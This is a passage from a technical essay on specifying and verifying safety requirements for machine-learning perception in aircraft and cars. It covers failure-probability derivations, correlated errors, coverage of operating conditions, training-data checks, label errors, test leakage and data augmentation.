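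The system must detect the sign from up to 85 metres away. At the maximum taxiing speed of 15.4 metres a second, a pilot who takes three seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 66 metres to stop. The remaining 19 metres last 1.2 seconds, which is long enough for twelve images at ten a second. The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of the twelve, so it fails if the network misses seven or more. If p is the probability of a miss in one image, and the misses are independent,

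P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of twelve. With p = 0.1 the result is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the allowance. The highest p that still meets the target is about 0.124. Pai sets the limit at 0.1, so the network needs a recall of at least 0.9 in testing.

The modest recall figure of 0.9 depends heavily on misses being independent across images. A sign half covered by snow looks much the same in all twelve images, so a network that misses it once will probably miss it again. In the extreme case, where the network misses all twelve images of one sign in ten and none of the others, its recall is still 0.9 but the failure probability is 0.1, which is 500 times the target.

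### The lane-centring case

Correlated errors matter even more when the target is stricter. Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, consider a car that keeps itself centred in a highway lane at 31 metres a second (about 70 miles an hour). A model detects the lane markings in each camera frame, a tracker estimates how far the car is from the centre, and a controller steers.

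The hazard is leaving the lane, and the system requirement is that the car stays within its safe drivable area with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour. Perception is allotted a little under half of that, 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. Within this limit, the error in the car's estimated sideways position must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames. At 100 frames a second, that is 1.43 seconds, in which the car travels about 44 metres. The car is 1.8 metres wide and the lane 3.7, so a centred car has 0.95 metres to spare on each side. When the model finds no markings, the tracker may extrapolate from earlier ones for at most 0.94 seconds, or 94 frames.

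Shahbeigi and colleagues then ask how accurate the model must be for the probability of 143 failures in a row to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. They assume that errors persist, so that each failure multiplies the probability of the next by 1.05. This limits the initial error rate to 0.027 per frame, so accuracy must be at least 0.973. But they adopt a requirement of 0.889, which allows errors in 11.1% of frames instead of 2.7%, about four times as many. They justify the lower figure by citing validation results and other safeguards in the vehicle, but give no calculation.

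If errors were independent, the lower figure would be more than enough. At an error rate of 11.1%, the probability that ten given frames in a row are all wrong is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, already below the target, and for 143 frames it is around 10⁻¹³⁷. If errors are strongly correlated, even 0.973 may be too low. The argument therefore depends on how correlated the errors are, and Shahbeigi and colleagues give no measurements to support the factor of 1.05.

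The growth model also allows probabilities greater than 1. Multiplying 143 failure probabilities, each 5% larger than the one before, reproduces the figure of 0.027, but the values exceed 1 after 75 frames. If they are capped at 1, an initial error rate of about 24% meets the same target, and the required accuracy is only about 0.76. Because this correction changes the permitted error rate ninefold, neither 0.973 nor 0.889 should be relied on heavily as a safety threshold.

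Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the full derivations to later work, and several of the figures can't be reproduced without them.

| Figure | Stated basis | Can a reader reproduce it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error of 0.66 m | Safe drivable area | No |
| 143 frames | Limit on how long the error may last | No |
| Failure probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Component failure statistics | No |
| Error rate of 0.027 | Growth model | Yes, but with probabilities above 1 |
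| Accuracy of 0.889 | Other safeguards and validation results | No |
| At most 79.8% of frames without a detection | Limit of 94 consecutive frames | Yes, if frames are independent |
| Recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995 | Combinations of errors within the limits | No |

Shahbeigi and colleagues obtain the recall and precision limits by combining the 79.8%, derived by assuming independent frames, with the 0.027, derived by assuming that errors reinforce one another. The limits are also inconsistent with the stricter accuracy figure. On a highway nearly every frame contains a lane marking, so a model that only just met both limits would be wrong in about 9% of frames, which is within the relaxed 11.1% but well above the stricter 2.7%.

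The model must also keep its average mean squared error in locating the markings below 0.66 metres. The unit is wrong, because squared error is measured in square metres. If the limit is 0.66 square metres, it allows a typical error of 0.81 metres, which is more than the intended 0.66 metres.

Shahbeigi and colleagues say that developers must eliminate failures that no probability can bound. For example, if a gap in the data has left a model unable to recognise some kind of marking, it will fail on every frame that shows one. They also say that any reproducible failure found in validation invalidates the earlier assumptions, so the team must go back through the safety process. A shortcut produces failures of this kind. A model that has learned to find lane markings by their contrast with dark asphalt may fail for as long as the car drives on pale concrete, however high its average accuracy.

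### Limiting runs of errors

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) handles correlation between errors better, by treating it separately for each condition. It splits the probability of a crash caused by faulty perception into three factors: how often the dangerous situation arises, how often the system then makes a sequence of errors that could cause a crash, and how often such a sequence does cause one. It divides the middle factor by conditions that affect perception, such as rain or the surface of another car. For each condition, a formula links the error rate per frame to the probability of the whole sequence. Errors caused by rain may be independent from frame to frame, but those caused by a car's reflective surface are correlated because the surface stays the same.

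Suppose a car waiting to turn left will pull out dangerously if its camera misses an oncoming car in five successive frames. Suppose also that the miss rate per frame is 10% in rain and 10% for cars with a reflective finish. In rain the misses are independent, so the probability of five in a row is 1 in 100,000. With the reflective finish, the camera misses one car in ten in every frame and always detects the others, so the probability is 1 in 10. Even if it rains 10% of the time and only one car in a thousand has the finish, the finish contributes a hundred times as much risk as rain.

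Simulations support this emphasis on sequences. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) studied a car following another vehicle. Raising the share of frames with a detection reduced collisions until that share reached about 75%, but not beyond. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. The 75% figure applies only to that simulated system, but the result shows that a higher average detection rate can prevent few additional collisions if long gaps remain.

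Some systems have a natural limit for these gaps. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a stopped-car scenario in which the tracker loses the car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. A requirement for that system could limit the probability of fourteen consecutive misses, and testers could count how often this happens in recorded drives.

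Salay and colleagues would also count only dangerous errors, such as missing a car 20 metres ahead. Missing one on the horizon may not count, whereas general measures such as recall and mean average precision count both errors equally.

### Finding the range of conditions

These derivations supply only the level of performance. AMLAS leaves the range of conditions to domain experts, who may well miss some. In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) propose a more systematic procedure for faults in car cameras. They start from an existing list of thirty noise factors, which engineers compiled from experience and expert advice, and drop those that affect only the timing of frames, not the picture. The result is a table of 22 factors in five types. Each factor has two or three states, such as "normal,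 low, high" for a scratched lens.

Combining the states within each type gives a grid of situations. The grids contain 72 situations for variations in manufacturing, 36 for ageing, 108 for use, 12 for the environment and 24 for interactions with the rest of the vehicle. The grid for use would have 144 situations, but the team removes combinations that contradict known links between factors, such as the link between a vehicle impact and a misplaced sensor.

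A team that tests each type separately has 252 situations to cover. It would never test a scratched lens in low light, because scratches belong to use and low light to the environment. A detector that copes with either one alone might well fail when they are combined. Crossing all five grids would include that combination, but would produce 72 × 36 × 108 × 12 × 24 situations, or about 80.6 million. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the choice of which combinations to test first to future work.

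The states need more precise definitions. In the example, a "low" scratch is one that AI perception can tolerate, and a "high" scratch is one that impairs detection. A requirement to work with low scratches would be met by definition, and one to work with high scratches would be impossible to meet. A testable requirement has to define each state by a property of the lens, such as the share of its area that is scratched.

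The list drops the timing factors, which makes sense for a model that processes single images. In the lane-centring car, however, a camera that delivered no frames for a second would use up the tracker's whole allowance. The list also leaves out unusual cases, such as reflections that create ghost objects.

Human ability can also be used to set the limits of a range. Shahbeigi and Hawkins describe work by Hu and colleagues, who argued that if a human driver can still recognise an object after a change to the image, the model should too. Testers can measure this limit by showing volunteers increasingly foggy pictures until they start failing to recognise the objects. The method is less suitable for factors such as electromagnetic interference, which have no natural human standard.

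Testing can reveal a shortcut only if changing one of the listed factors disrupts it. The six stop-sign factors include weather, light and damage but nothing about the sign's surroundings. If every test picture shows a sign beside a painted stop line, a detector that has learned to find the line could pass in most of the 1,728 slices and then miss a sign on a road with no line. To catch this, the team would have to suspect it and add "stop line present or absent" as a seventh factor, which would double the number of slices.

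### Separate or joint requirements

AMLAS separates performance requirements, which set the score, from robustness requirements, which set the range of conditions over which that score must hold. In the camera paper, Shahbeigi and colleagues argue that the two are inseparable and that every performance requirement should state the conditions under which it applies. The lane-centring study takes the same position. It divides the operational design domain (ODD) into partial operational domains, such as a highway in sun or a highway in rain, and attaches one or more of them to each set of performance requirements. Together, the partial domains must cover everything in the ODD that affects the model.

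A conventional requirement shows why the conditions and limits have to be explicit. Shahbeigi and colleagues give the example of a lane detector that must report lane positions whenever the markings are visible. For a model that is sometimes wrong, this doesn't say how often it may fail or for how long. Their own template has places for the context, the metric, the acceptable value, the number of inputs, the probability of failure and the confidence. A stop-sign requirement with these elements might read as follows, with invented figures:

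> In daylight fog with a visibility of 100 to 200 metres, at speeds up to 50 km/h, the detector shall not miss a stop sign within 80 metres in more than five consecutive frames. The probability of failing to meet this criterion shall be below 1 in 10,000 per sign, demonstrated with 95% confidence.

If the AMLAS robustness requirement means that the model must reach 0.90 in every viable slice, it is equivalent to attaching that limit to each slice. Stating it as a separate requirement is shorter and prevents a developer from quietly relaxing the limit in difficult conditions. However, with a single score, developers may report a pooled average instead, and one score is suitable only if every condition calls for the same performance.

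That assumption is often wrong. If the aircraft in Pai's example taxied slowly enough for the camera to take 24 images of a sign instead of 12, and six detections were still enough, a recall of about 0.60 would meet the same target, provided the misses were independent. If the vehicle slows down in fog, the team can therefore justify a lower limit there by recalculating it from the hazard. Without the recalculation, a developer could write "0.60 in fog" only because the model scored 0.60.

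No experiment has compared the two forms. The stop-sign example is an illustration, the camera paper is a position paper that assumes its expert consultation, and the lane-centring study reports no results from a trained model, so there is no evidence yet that either form leads to models that generalise better. The joint form is still the better choice for an assessor, because each requirement identifies the slice of test data that could prove it false. It works only if the team fixes the conditions and limits before seeing the model's scores, and pairs the lower limits with the speed restrictions or other measures that justify them.

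## Specifying and checking the training data

A requirement that a model work in fog affects the model mainly through the examples the developer collects. If the training set contains no fog, the requirement doesn't change the model. So the developer must turn each requirement into a description of the data, collect data to match it, and check the result.

### Data in place of a written design

Conventional aircraft software has two levels of requirements. High-level requirements specify what the software must do, and low-level requirements specify how, often with formulas or pseudocode. Banks and Ashmore (2019), in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, argue that training data takes the place of the low-level requirements, because it largely determines how the trained model behaves. They start from seven checks that DO-178C, a key standard for aircraft software, applies to low-level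 requirements, and derive nine areas in which a developer needs confidence in the data.

The example is a fictional drone that must recognise when it has landed on an unprepared strip. A network takes the drone's vertical and horizontal acceleration, its height from a laser altimeter and its airspeed as inputs. It outputs one of four states: in air, on approach, landing or landed.

| The data must | In the landing example |
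| --- | --- |
| Relate to the intent of the high-level requirement | Records labelled "landing" show real landings, including the odd-looking ones |
| Be free of bias | The test flights did not all take place in similar weather |
| Be sufficient | No important condition is nearly empty |
| Be correct in form and meaning | Values lie in the right ranges, and synthetic records match real ones |
| Cover normal and robustness behaviour | Some records show a failed sensor |
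| Be self-consistent | Similar readings do not carry contradictory labels |
| Conform to standards | As for conventional software |
| Suit the target computer | As for conventional software |
| Be verifiable | Somebody can check the data, though perhaps not the general behaviour it is meant to produce |

For robustness, Banks and Ashmore suggest including records in which the altimeter is stuck at 100 feet while every other sensor indicates a landing. They think it reasonable to expect the network to cope with one failed input out of four, but not three at once. Developers can rarely reproduce such failures safely in flight, so most of these records will be synthetic.

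Self-consistency can be harder to achieve. On wet ground, stray reflections may make the altimeter read high, and a very smooth touchdown barely registers on the accelerometers. The readings then look like flight, although they are labelled "landing". If the four readings can't distinguish landing from flight in such cases, collecting more of the same records would not help, and the team may have to add a sensor.

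Banks and Ashmore call their nine areas a bare minimum. The comparison with written requirements is limited, because a written rule covers every input of a certain kind, while a dataset covers only its own examples. The training procedure determines how the model handles other inputs. The cow photographs described earlier, for example, fitted a rule about cows and a rule about grass equally well.

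Teams therefore need a written description of the data. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) proposes a data set specification that lists attributes derived from the operational design domain (ODD) and states which data the team must collect, under what conditions, and how to verify it. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai and Adibhatla (2023) define an aircraft system's ODD by its parameters and the categories of data the system can encounter, whereas carmakers usually start from driving scenarios. For the stop-sign detector, each image would have a record of the rain, fog, glare, light, obscuration and damage it shows, as well as the camera and location. The team needs these records to count, for example, how many images show heavy rain.

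### Four properties and five requirements

AMLAS groups data requirements under four properties from Ashmore and colleagues' survey. Data is relevant if it matches the setting where the system will work. It is complete if it covers the conditions in the robustness requirements for every class, accurate if measurements and labels are correct within stated limits, and balanced if every class has enough examples. Paterson and colleagues write five requirements for the stop-sign example and illustrate how a developer might answer them.

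| Requirement | Property | Answer in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DR1: images are sufficiently representative of those from the vehicle's camera | Relevance | The camera was a different one, with comparable performance and identical resolution |
| DR2: all signs shown are found on UK roads | Relevance | The images come from Germany, so the team must remove irrelevant signs |
| DR3: each box contains the whole stop sign, even if something obscures it | Accuracy | Trained staff drew the boxes, and someone checked a random sample |
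| DR4: every sign in the Highway Code has the same number of samples | Balance | The team merged rare wildlife signs into one class and discarded surplus speed signs |
| DR5: samples represent each viable combination of conditions | Completeness | There was too little heavy rain, so the team added synthetic samples |

An assessor should question all five answers. Cameras with identical resolution (DR1) can still differ in colour, exposure, lens distortion and mounting height, and the retina-grading models mentioned earlier differed more from one another on images from an unfamiliar type of camera. Photographing the same few hundred signs with both cameras and comparing the detector's results would provide better evidence.

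The German images are a more serious problem. Ashmore and colleagues use a dataset of only German signs as an example of data that is irrelevant to UK roads. Deleting the foreign signs satisfies the wording of DR2, but the remaining images still show traffic on the right, with most signs on the right-hand verge. A detector could learn to expect signs there, much as the network trained on stars and moons learned position. Deleting images also can't add the signs that exist only in Britain, so the dataset can't meet DR4. Some signs also look alike but mean different things in the two countries. For example, a disc reading "50" means a limit of 50 km/h (about 31 mph) in Germany and 50 mph in Britain.

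A box around the entire picture would satisfy DR3 as worded, because it contains the whole sign. Suppose a sign measures 40 by 40 pixels and the annotator draws a box of 60 by 60 around it. A detector that outlines the sign perfectly would overlap the label by only 1,600/3,600, or 44%. Testers often require 50%, so they would count the perfect detection as an error. DR3 also needs an upper limit on the size of the box, such as a margin of at most two pixels.

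The evidence for DR3 has gaps too. Paterson and colleagues describe training staff to label partly obscured vehicles, although the requirement is about signs, and they do not say how large the random sample is. If a checker finds no fault in 300 boxes, the error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. But if 2% of the signs are obscured, the sample contains only about six obscured signs, whose boxes are the hardest to draw, so the checker should sample those separately.

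The team meets DR4 partly by changing the classes. Treating deer and toad warnings as the same sign may be harmless, but the team should justify this by considering the hazards, because hitting a deer can kill a driver. A dataset with equal class counts can also be imbalanced within a class. For example, it can hold 1,000 images of every sign but show all the stop signs in daylight. Ashmore and colleagues give the example of volunteer data in which almost everyone is between 20 and 40. They say such imbalances are easy to detect, but how they affect a model and how to correct for them are still open questions.

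In the answer to DR5, the team counts images with heavy rain, which is only one factor. The requirement is about combinations of factors, and a dataset with many rainy images and many dark images may contain none that are both.

### How many combinations to cover

The six factors in the example give 1,728 combinations. At 100 images each, a complete set needs 172,800 images of stop signs alone. Under AMLAS, the conditions should be present for all classes, so the data for a detector of 150 kinds of sign would have to cover 259,200 slices. Excluding impossible combinations reduces these figures, but they are still large.

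Software testers have long faced similar numbers, and they often test every pair of settings instead of every combination. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to data. The stop-sign factors have 183 pairs of levels, such as "high rain with dark light" or "medium fog with 10% obscured". Each image shows 15 of them, one for each pair of factors. Rain and fog alone have 4 × 4 = 16 pairs, and an image can show only one of these, so covering every pair even once takes at least 16 images.

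A set of 16 images leaves out most combinations of three conditions. Rain, fog and glare, for example, can be combined in 64 ways, and 16 images can show at most a quarter of them. Paterson and colleagues name fog with an obscured sign in low light as an especially hard case, but a set that covers every pair of settings may not include it.

The other approach is to collect images in proportion to how often their conditions occur on the road. This gives a fair estimate of average performance but very few rare cases. Suppose thick fog appears in 0.5% of images, a half-hidden sign in 1% and darkness in 20%, and that the three are independent. Only one image in 100,000 would show all three.

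| Choice | Minimum for six factors | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every combination | 1,728 images, less impossible cases | Factors nobody listed, and how common each combination is |
| Every pair | At least 16 images | Most combinations of three or more conditions |
| Expected frequency | No fixed number | Rare conditions, including dangerous ones |

Teams can combine these methods. They could collect data at the expected frequencies, add images until every pair appears in a minimum number of images, and then add the combinations that the hazard analysis identifies as dangerous.

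Cody and colleagues tested whether covering pairs of factor values in the training data predicts a model's success. They trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits, on which it was 99% accurate, and tested it on digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how dark the image is, and its region on a second network's map of the images. They then separated the rotated images whose pairs had all appeared in training from those with at least one new pair.

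| Rotation | Accuracy, all pairs seen in training | Accuracy, at least one new pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15° | 96% | 81% |
| 45° | 49% | 18% |
| 90° | 21% | 9% |

Images with new pairs are harder for the network. But at 45 degrees of rotation, more than 8,300 of the 10,000 images had no new pair, and the network still got half of them wrong. Full pair coverage therefore did not show that the model would work. Cody and colleagues also report no correlation between coverage and error when they left out the map region, the only factor sensitive to rotation. A team can use coverage to find gaps only if its list of factors includes the one that matters. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites earlier work in which a dataset with greater coverage produced a better model, though the same condition applies.

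### EASA's study of data checks

EASA commissioned MLEAP, a two-year project, to find practical ways of meeting EASA's objectives, including those for data. The contractors were Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis, and their conclusions are not official EASA positions. In slides presenting the results (EASA, 2024), a dataset is complete if it sufficiently covers the whole ODD and representative if its key characteristics are distributed as in actual use.

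Completeness and representativeness conflict. Developers make a dataset more complete by adding rare cases, but those cases are then overrepresented in the data. The project found this conflict in recordings for a system that transcribes air traffic control speech. Women spoke in about 50% of the controllers' recordings, compared with a reference figure of 20% for the profession, so the contractors scored representation as inadequate. But the extra recordings of women probably help a system that has to understand every controller, and reducing their share to 20% could make it worse.

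The contractors reviewed more than 80 methods, selected about 20 for testing on small public datasets, and tried the more promising ones on three aviation applications: speech transcription, detection of damage on aircraft surfaces, and collision avoidance for drones.

| Method | What it does | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Principal component analysis | Reduces the data to a plot that people can inspect | Altered copies of damage photographs made the plot denser but reduced its spread |
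| Graph-based search | Lists the broadest combinations of conditions with too few samples | Useful for completeness with a few categorical factors, but depends on the chosen threshold |
| Entropy | Measures how much information the images in each class contain | A coarse first check, since a class may just be harder |
| Similarity between samples | Compares numerical representations of recordings | None of four speech representations captured meaning |
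| Cleanlab, a software package | Flags probable label errors, outliers and near-duplicates | Reduces human checking but cannot replace it |
| Neuron coverage | Records which parts of a trained network respond to the data | Needs access to the model's internals |
| Feature-space measures | Examine how a trained model separates the classes | Inconclusive on the aviation data |
| Risk-based review | Compares the data with categories that experts define | Widely applicable but heavily dependent on the experts |

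The collision-avoidance data shows how much the expert categories matter. The contractors sorted its 94 million samples by the distance between the aircraft and, for the exercise, called anything beyond 2,000 feet safe. Nearly 95% of the samples fell into that category and none into the one for 1,001 to 2,000 feet. The contractors concluded that their categories were unsuitable but declined to redraw them to fit the data, because an expert should set categories from knowledge of the application. This was right, because categories fitted to a dataset will always make it look well distributed.

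The contractors inferred from neuron activations on the lightning-damage test set that the model had learned a robust representation and that the data was fairly representative. The slides list 28 training images, six validation images and three test images for lightning strikes. Accuracy on three images can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, and if the analysis used only those three, it can't support either conclusion.

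EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the project's final report, says data quality management is at "a low degree of maturity". It advises developers never to rely on a single method, and to check data against the ODD before training and through the model's behaviour afterwards. It found no ready-made method for defining clear data requirements before collection. For now, it suggests asking system designers to document whether they have ensured that the data are complete and representative, which method they used, and why they chose it. Experts can then judge the reasoning, which makes their knowledge of the application an important part of the check.

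### Wrong labels, leaks and artificial rain

Label errors are easier to measure than completeness. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used trained models to flag doubtful labels in ten widely used test sets, then asked people to check them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and about 6% in the ImageNet validation set. A model that classified every ImageNet image correctly would therefore score about 94% against those labels and fail a 95% accuracy requirement.

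Label errors can also change which of two models scores higher. Northcutt and colleagues found that, on corrected ImageNet labels, the smaller network ResNet-18 would beat the larger ResNet-50 if the originally mislabelled images were only 6% more common. The larger network had apparently learned to reproduce some of the labelling mistakes. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam for language models, also contain errors.

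EASA's contractors used Cleanlab to flag 120 probable label errors, 722 near-duplicates and 2,602 outliers among 60,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Such tools work best on scattered mistakes. If annotators miss a random 2% of stop signs, a good model will still detect those signs, and the tool can flag the mismatch with the labels. But if annotators never label signs that are half hidden by leaves, the model will learn to ignore them too, leaving no mismatch to flag. This consistent omission is more dangerous, and a person has to look at the half-hidden signs to find it.

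Test scores also mislead when information leaks from the training data. Barz and Denzler (2020), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, found that 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and 10% of those in CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small pictures, had duplicates or near-duplicates in the training set. If a tenth of the test images are duplicates, a model that is right on all of them and on 80% of the others scores 82%.

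Video makes this problem much worse. The camera in the stop-sign example takes about 58 frames of each sign. A developer who randomly assigns frames to training and testing in a ratio of four to one will put about 46 frames of each sign in the training set and 12 in the test set. Practically every sign in the test set will then also appear in the training set. EASA's guidance against shared data points would not prevent this, because neighbouring frames are different data points. The developer should assign whole signs, or better, whole roads, to one set or the other.

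Counting duplicates separately in the training and test sets does not detect test images that resemble training images. EASA's contractors reported near-duplicates for 3.9% of the training images and 0.9% of the test images in the photographs of dents, but those figures don't include matches between the two sets.

Ashmore and colleagues describe a related fault, "leakage", in which training data contains information that the system will not have in use. For example, patient ID numbers may follow a distinctive pattern for people a hospital has already diagnosed. Ashmore and colleagues suggest looking for features that predict the answer surprisingly well, which could also uncover shortcuts such as the metal token in the X-rays. They regard reliable detection as an unsolved problem.

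A different risk with synthetic data is that it may omit parts of the real conditions. A program that draws rain streaks on a dry photograph may leave out the spray from other cars, the reflections on the road and the drops on the lens. A detector trained on these pictures may work on images with artificial streaks and still fail in real rain. Ashmore and colleagues list showing that synthetic data suits the real operating conditions, and not some peculiarity of the simulator, as an open challenge. Banks and Ashmore add that generating data from a limited set of recordings can amplify any bias in them.

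In the stop-sign example, the team may also use altered images in its verification data where it can't obtain real ones. If the same program draws the rain in both sets, the detector can pass the independent test and still have the same weakness. The team should keep any real rain images it has for verification, even if only a few hundred, and compare the detector's scores on real and synthetic rain. A large difference would mean that the synthetic images had not filled the gap in DR5.

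### Whether varied data teaches general features

All these checks cover only the conditions that someone has listed. Data requirements would be much more useful if training on varied data also made a model work in other conditions.

The best-known evidence comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web. Earlier models trained on ImageNet's photographs did badly on drawings and paintings of the same objects, but CLIP did far better. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to find out why in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They measured how far a model's accuracy on unusual images exceeds the level predicted from its accuracy on ordinary ones, so that a model that is simply more accurate overall does not count as more robust.

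Fang and colleagues recovered the original captions of about 460,000 ImageNet photographs and trained models on the photographs and captions the way OpenAI had trained CLIP. The models were no more robust than ordinary classifiers trained on the same photographs. Fang and colleagues concluded that more diverse training images mainly caused CLIP's advantage in robustness, and that the captions, training method and dataset size contributed little or nothing.

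CLIP may have done well on drawings because training on varied images gave it features that hold across styles, or because its training data contained drawings. In a 2023 study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues took LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, removed the images that closely resembled the test pictures, and trained CLIP on the rest. CLIP still performed well, so near-copies of the test pictures could not explain its success on drawings.

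But removing near-copies leaves other drawings in the training set. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, ambiguous or renditions, which include sketches, paintings and graphics. They trained classifiers on part of this set to sort the whole collection of 200 million images. At least 7.9% of the collection were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. The 2023 study had removed about 12 million images from its dataset, but at least 6.4% of the remainder, or another 12 million, were still renditions.

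Mayilvahanan and colleagues built a set of 57 million natural images and trained CLIP only on those images, and the resulting model performed noticeably worse on renditions. They conclude that examples of the same style in the training data explain a significant portion of CLIP's performance, and that training on web-scale data creates an illusion of generalisation to new styles. "Illusion" is a little strong, because they also found that training on one style gives the model some ability on the other.

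The experiment may understate the effect of removing drawings. On held-out labelled images, about 5% of those the classifier marked as natural were ambiguous images or renditions. At that rate, the set of 57 million would contain nearly three million of them, and any drawings among them would have helped the model. But a sketch differs from a photograph more than a foggy road differs from a clear one, so a model may transfer more easily between kinds of weather.

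Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, controlled the variety by training CLIP models on chosen mixtures of styles and object classes. Models needed a greater variety of styles in training to perform well on a new style, which supports the view that varied data teaches some general features. But a model trained on only some classes in a given style could do worse on the remaining classes in that style than a model trained on no examples of the style. If the same is true of road signs, adding fog images for speed signs only could make a detector worse at finding stop signs in fog. This is a good reason to require each condition for every class, as AMLAS does.

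Varied data therefore seems to help models generalise to new conditions, but a good deal of its benefit comes from covering more conditions in training, so that fewer are new to the model. This is still valuable for a product with a well-defined ODD, because the developer can collect images of the conditions the ODD lists. It gives much less support to claims about performance in conditions outside the ODD.

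Starting from a model that someone else has trained also affects what counts as a test of generalisation. In Paterson and colleagues' example, the detector reuses a network from an autonomous truck. If the truck's data included fog, the detector's success in fog shows that it can handle a familiar condition, but is little evidence that it can handle new ones. The team can learn more by training a second model from scratch, with every foggy image removed, and testing it in fog. The score would not measure the product's own performance, but it would indicate how well the team's data and training method generalise to a condition missing from the data.

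## Training on altered and adversarial inputs

A team that can't collect enough photographs of signs in fog can alter the photographs it has. In data augmentation, a training program changes images at random and keeps their original labels. Developers train nearly every image model on some altered images, even if only shifted or cropped ones. A robustness requirement gives the team a reason to choose the alterations deliberately and an assessor a reason to ask what effect they had.

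### Alterations that keep the label correct

Augmentation relies on the altered picture still having the same correct label. A stop sign that is slightly darker, blurred or tilted by five degrees is still a stop sign. A mirrored picture of a cow still shows a cow, but mirroring turns a "turn left" sign into a "turn right" sign. Mild blur leaves a "30" distinguishable from an "80", while heavy blur can remove the difference and train the model to give a confident answer without evidence. For a detector, the program must also move the bounding box with the sign, and a random crop may remove the sign altogether.

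Which alterations are safe depends on the field. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) measured how much accuracy models lost when shape, texture or colour was removed from images. Models for everyday photographs depended most on shape, but models for medical images depended more on colour. Random colour changes could therefore help a cow classifier but remove information that a medical model needs, so someone who knows the task has to approve the list of alterations.

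The training program usually applies a random alteration, at a random strength, each time it loads an image. Over 90 passes through the data, the model may be trained on 90 versions of the same photograph. Features that the alterations scramble stop predicting the label, so relying on them no longer reduces the training error.

In the cow photographs described earlier, the rule "grass means cow" was right 95% of the time, and a model that recognised the animals was right 94% of the time. Turning the pictures grey would remove the green but leave the texture of the grass, so the rule would probably still work. Suppose instead that the program pastes the animal onto a random background in half the images. The grass rule is then right for 95% of the unaltered images and 50% of the altered ones, or 72.5% overall. Recognising the animal now gives the lower training error, provided the pasted animals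 are as easy to recognise as before.

Altering the grass in training images works because someone suspected that the model relied on it. Augmentation would be much more useful in a standard if training on some alterations also prepared a model for others.

### Does the gain carry over?

Early evidence suggested that training a network on one kind of distortion may not help it handle even a similar one. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained versions of ResNet-50 to sort pictures into 16 everyday categories, where guessing is right about 6% of the time. Networks trained on one kind of distortion far outperformed human volunteers on that distortion. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored close to chance on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel but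 looks much the same to people.

Training on more kinds of distortion didn't solve the problem. Two further networks were each trained on eight image conditions, with one of the two noise types left out, and reached high accuracy on all eight. They scored 11% to 14% on the omitted noise. A network trained directly on that noise scored above 70%, so the task was learnable. The experiment used a short list of distortions and applied only one at a time, so a more varied mixture might have done better. But the results show that a model trained to handle eight conditions won't necessarily handle a ninth.

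*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a shared test for this problem and the set of corrupted pictures on which the 50 differently seeded models disagreed. It applies 15 corruptions at five severities to each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, producing 3.75 million pictures (*Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition*, 2019). The four groups of corruptions are noise, blur, weather, and digital faults such as heavy compression.

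Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares each network with AlexNet, an influential network from 2012:

corruption error = network's errors over the five severities / AlexNet's errors over the same five

If a network misclassifies 48% of foggy images and AlexNet misclassifies 80%, the network's corruption error for fog is 48/80, or 60%. The overall score is the mean over all 15 corruptions, and lower is better. A network can improve its score by making fewer errors on all images, including clean ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that this explained most of the improvement from AlexNet to the later ResNet models, since the additional accuracy lost to corruption hardly changed.

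The benchmark prohibits training on its test corruptions. An earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), bars all 75 combinations of corruption and severity but allows developers to use any other training data.

One of the best-known improvements under this rule came from repainting photographs. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) first made pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people classified by shape 96% of the time and a standard ResNet-50 did so 22% of the time. The researchers then redrew every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made surface texture useless for telling the classes apart. A network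 trained on the repainted pictures classified by shape 81% of the time.

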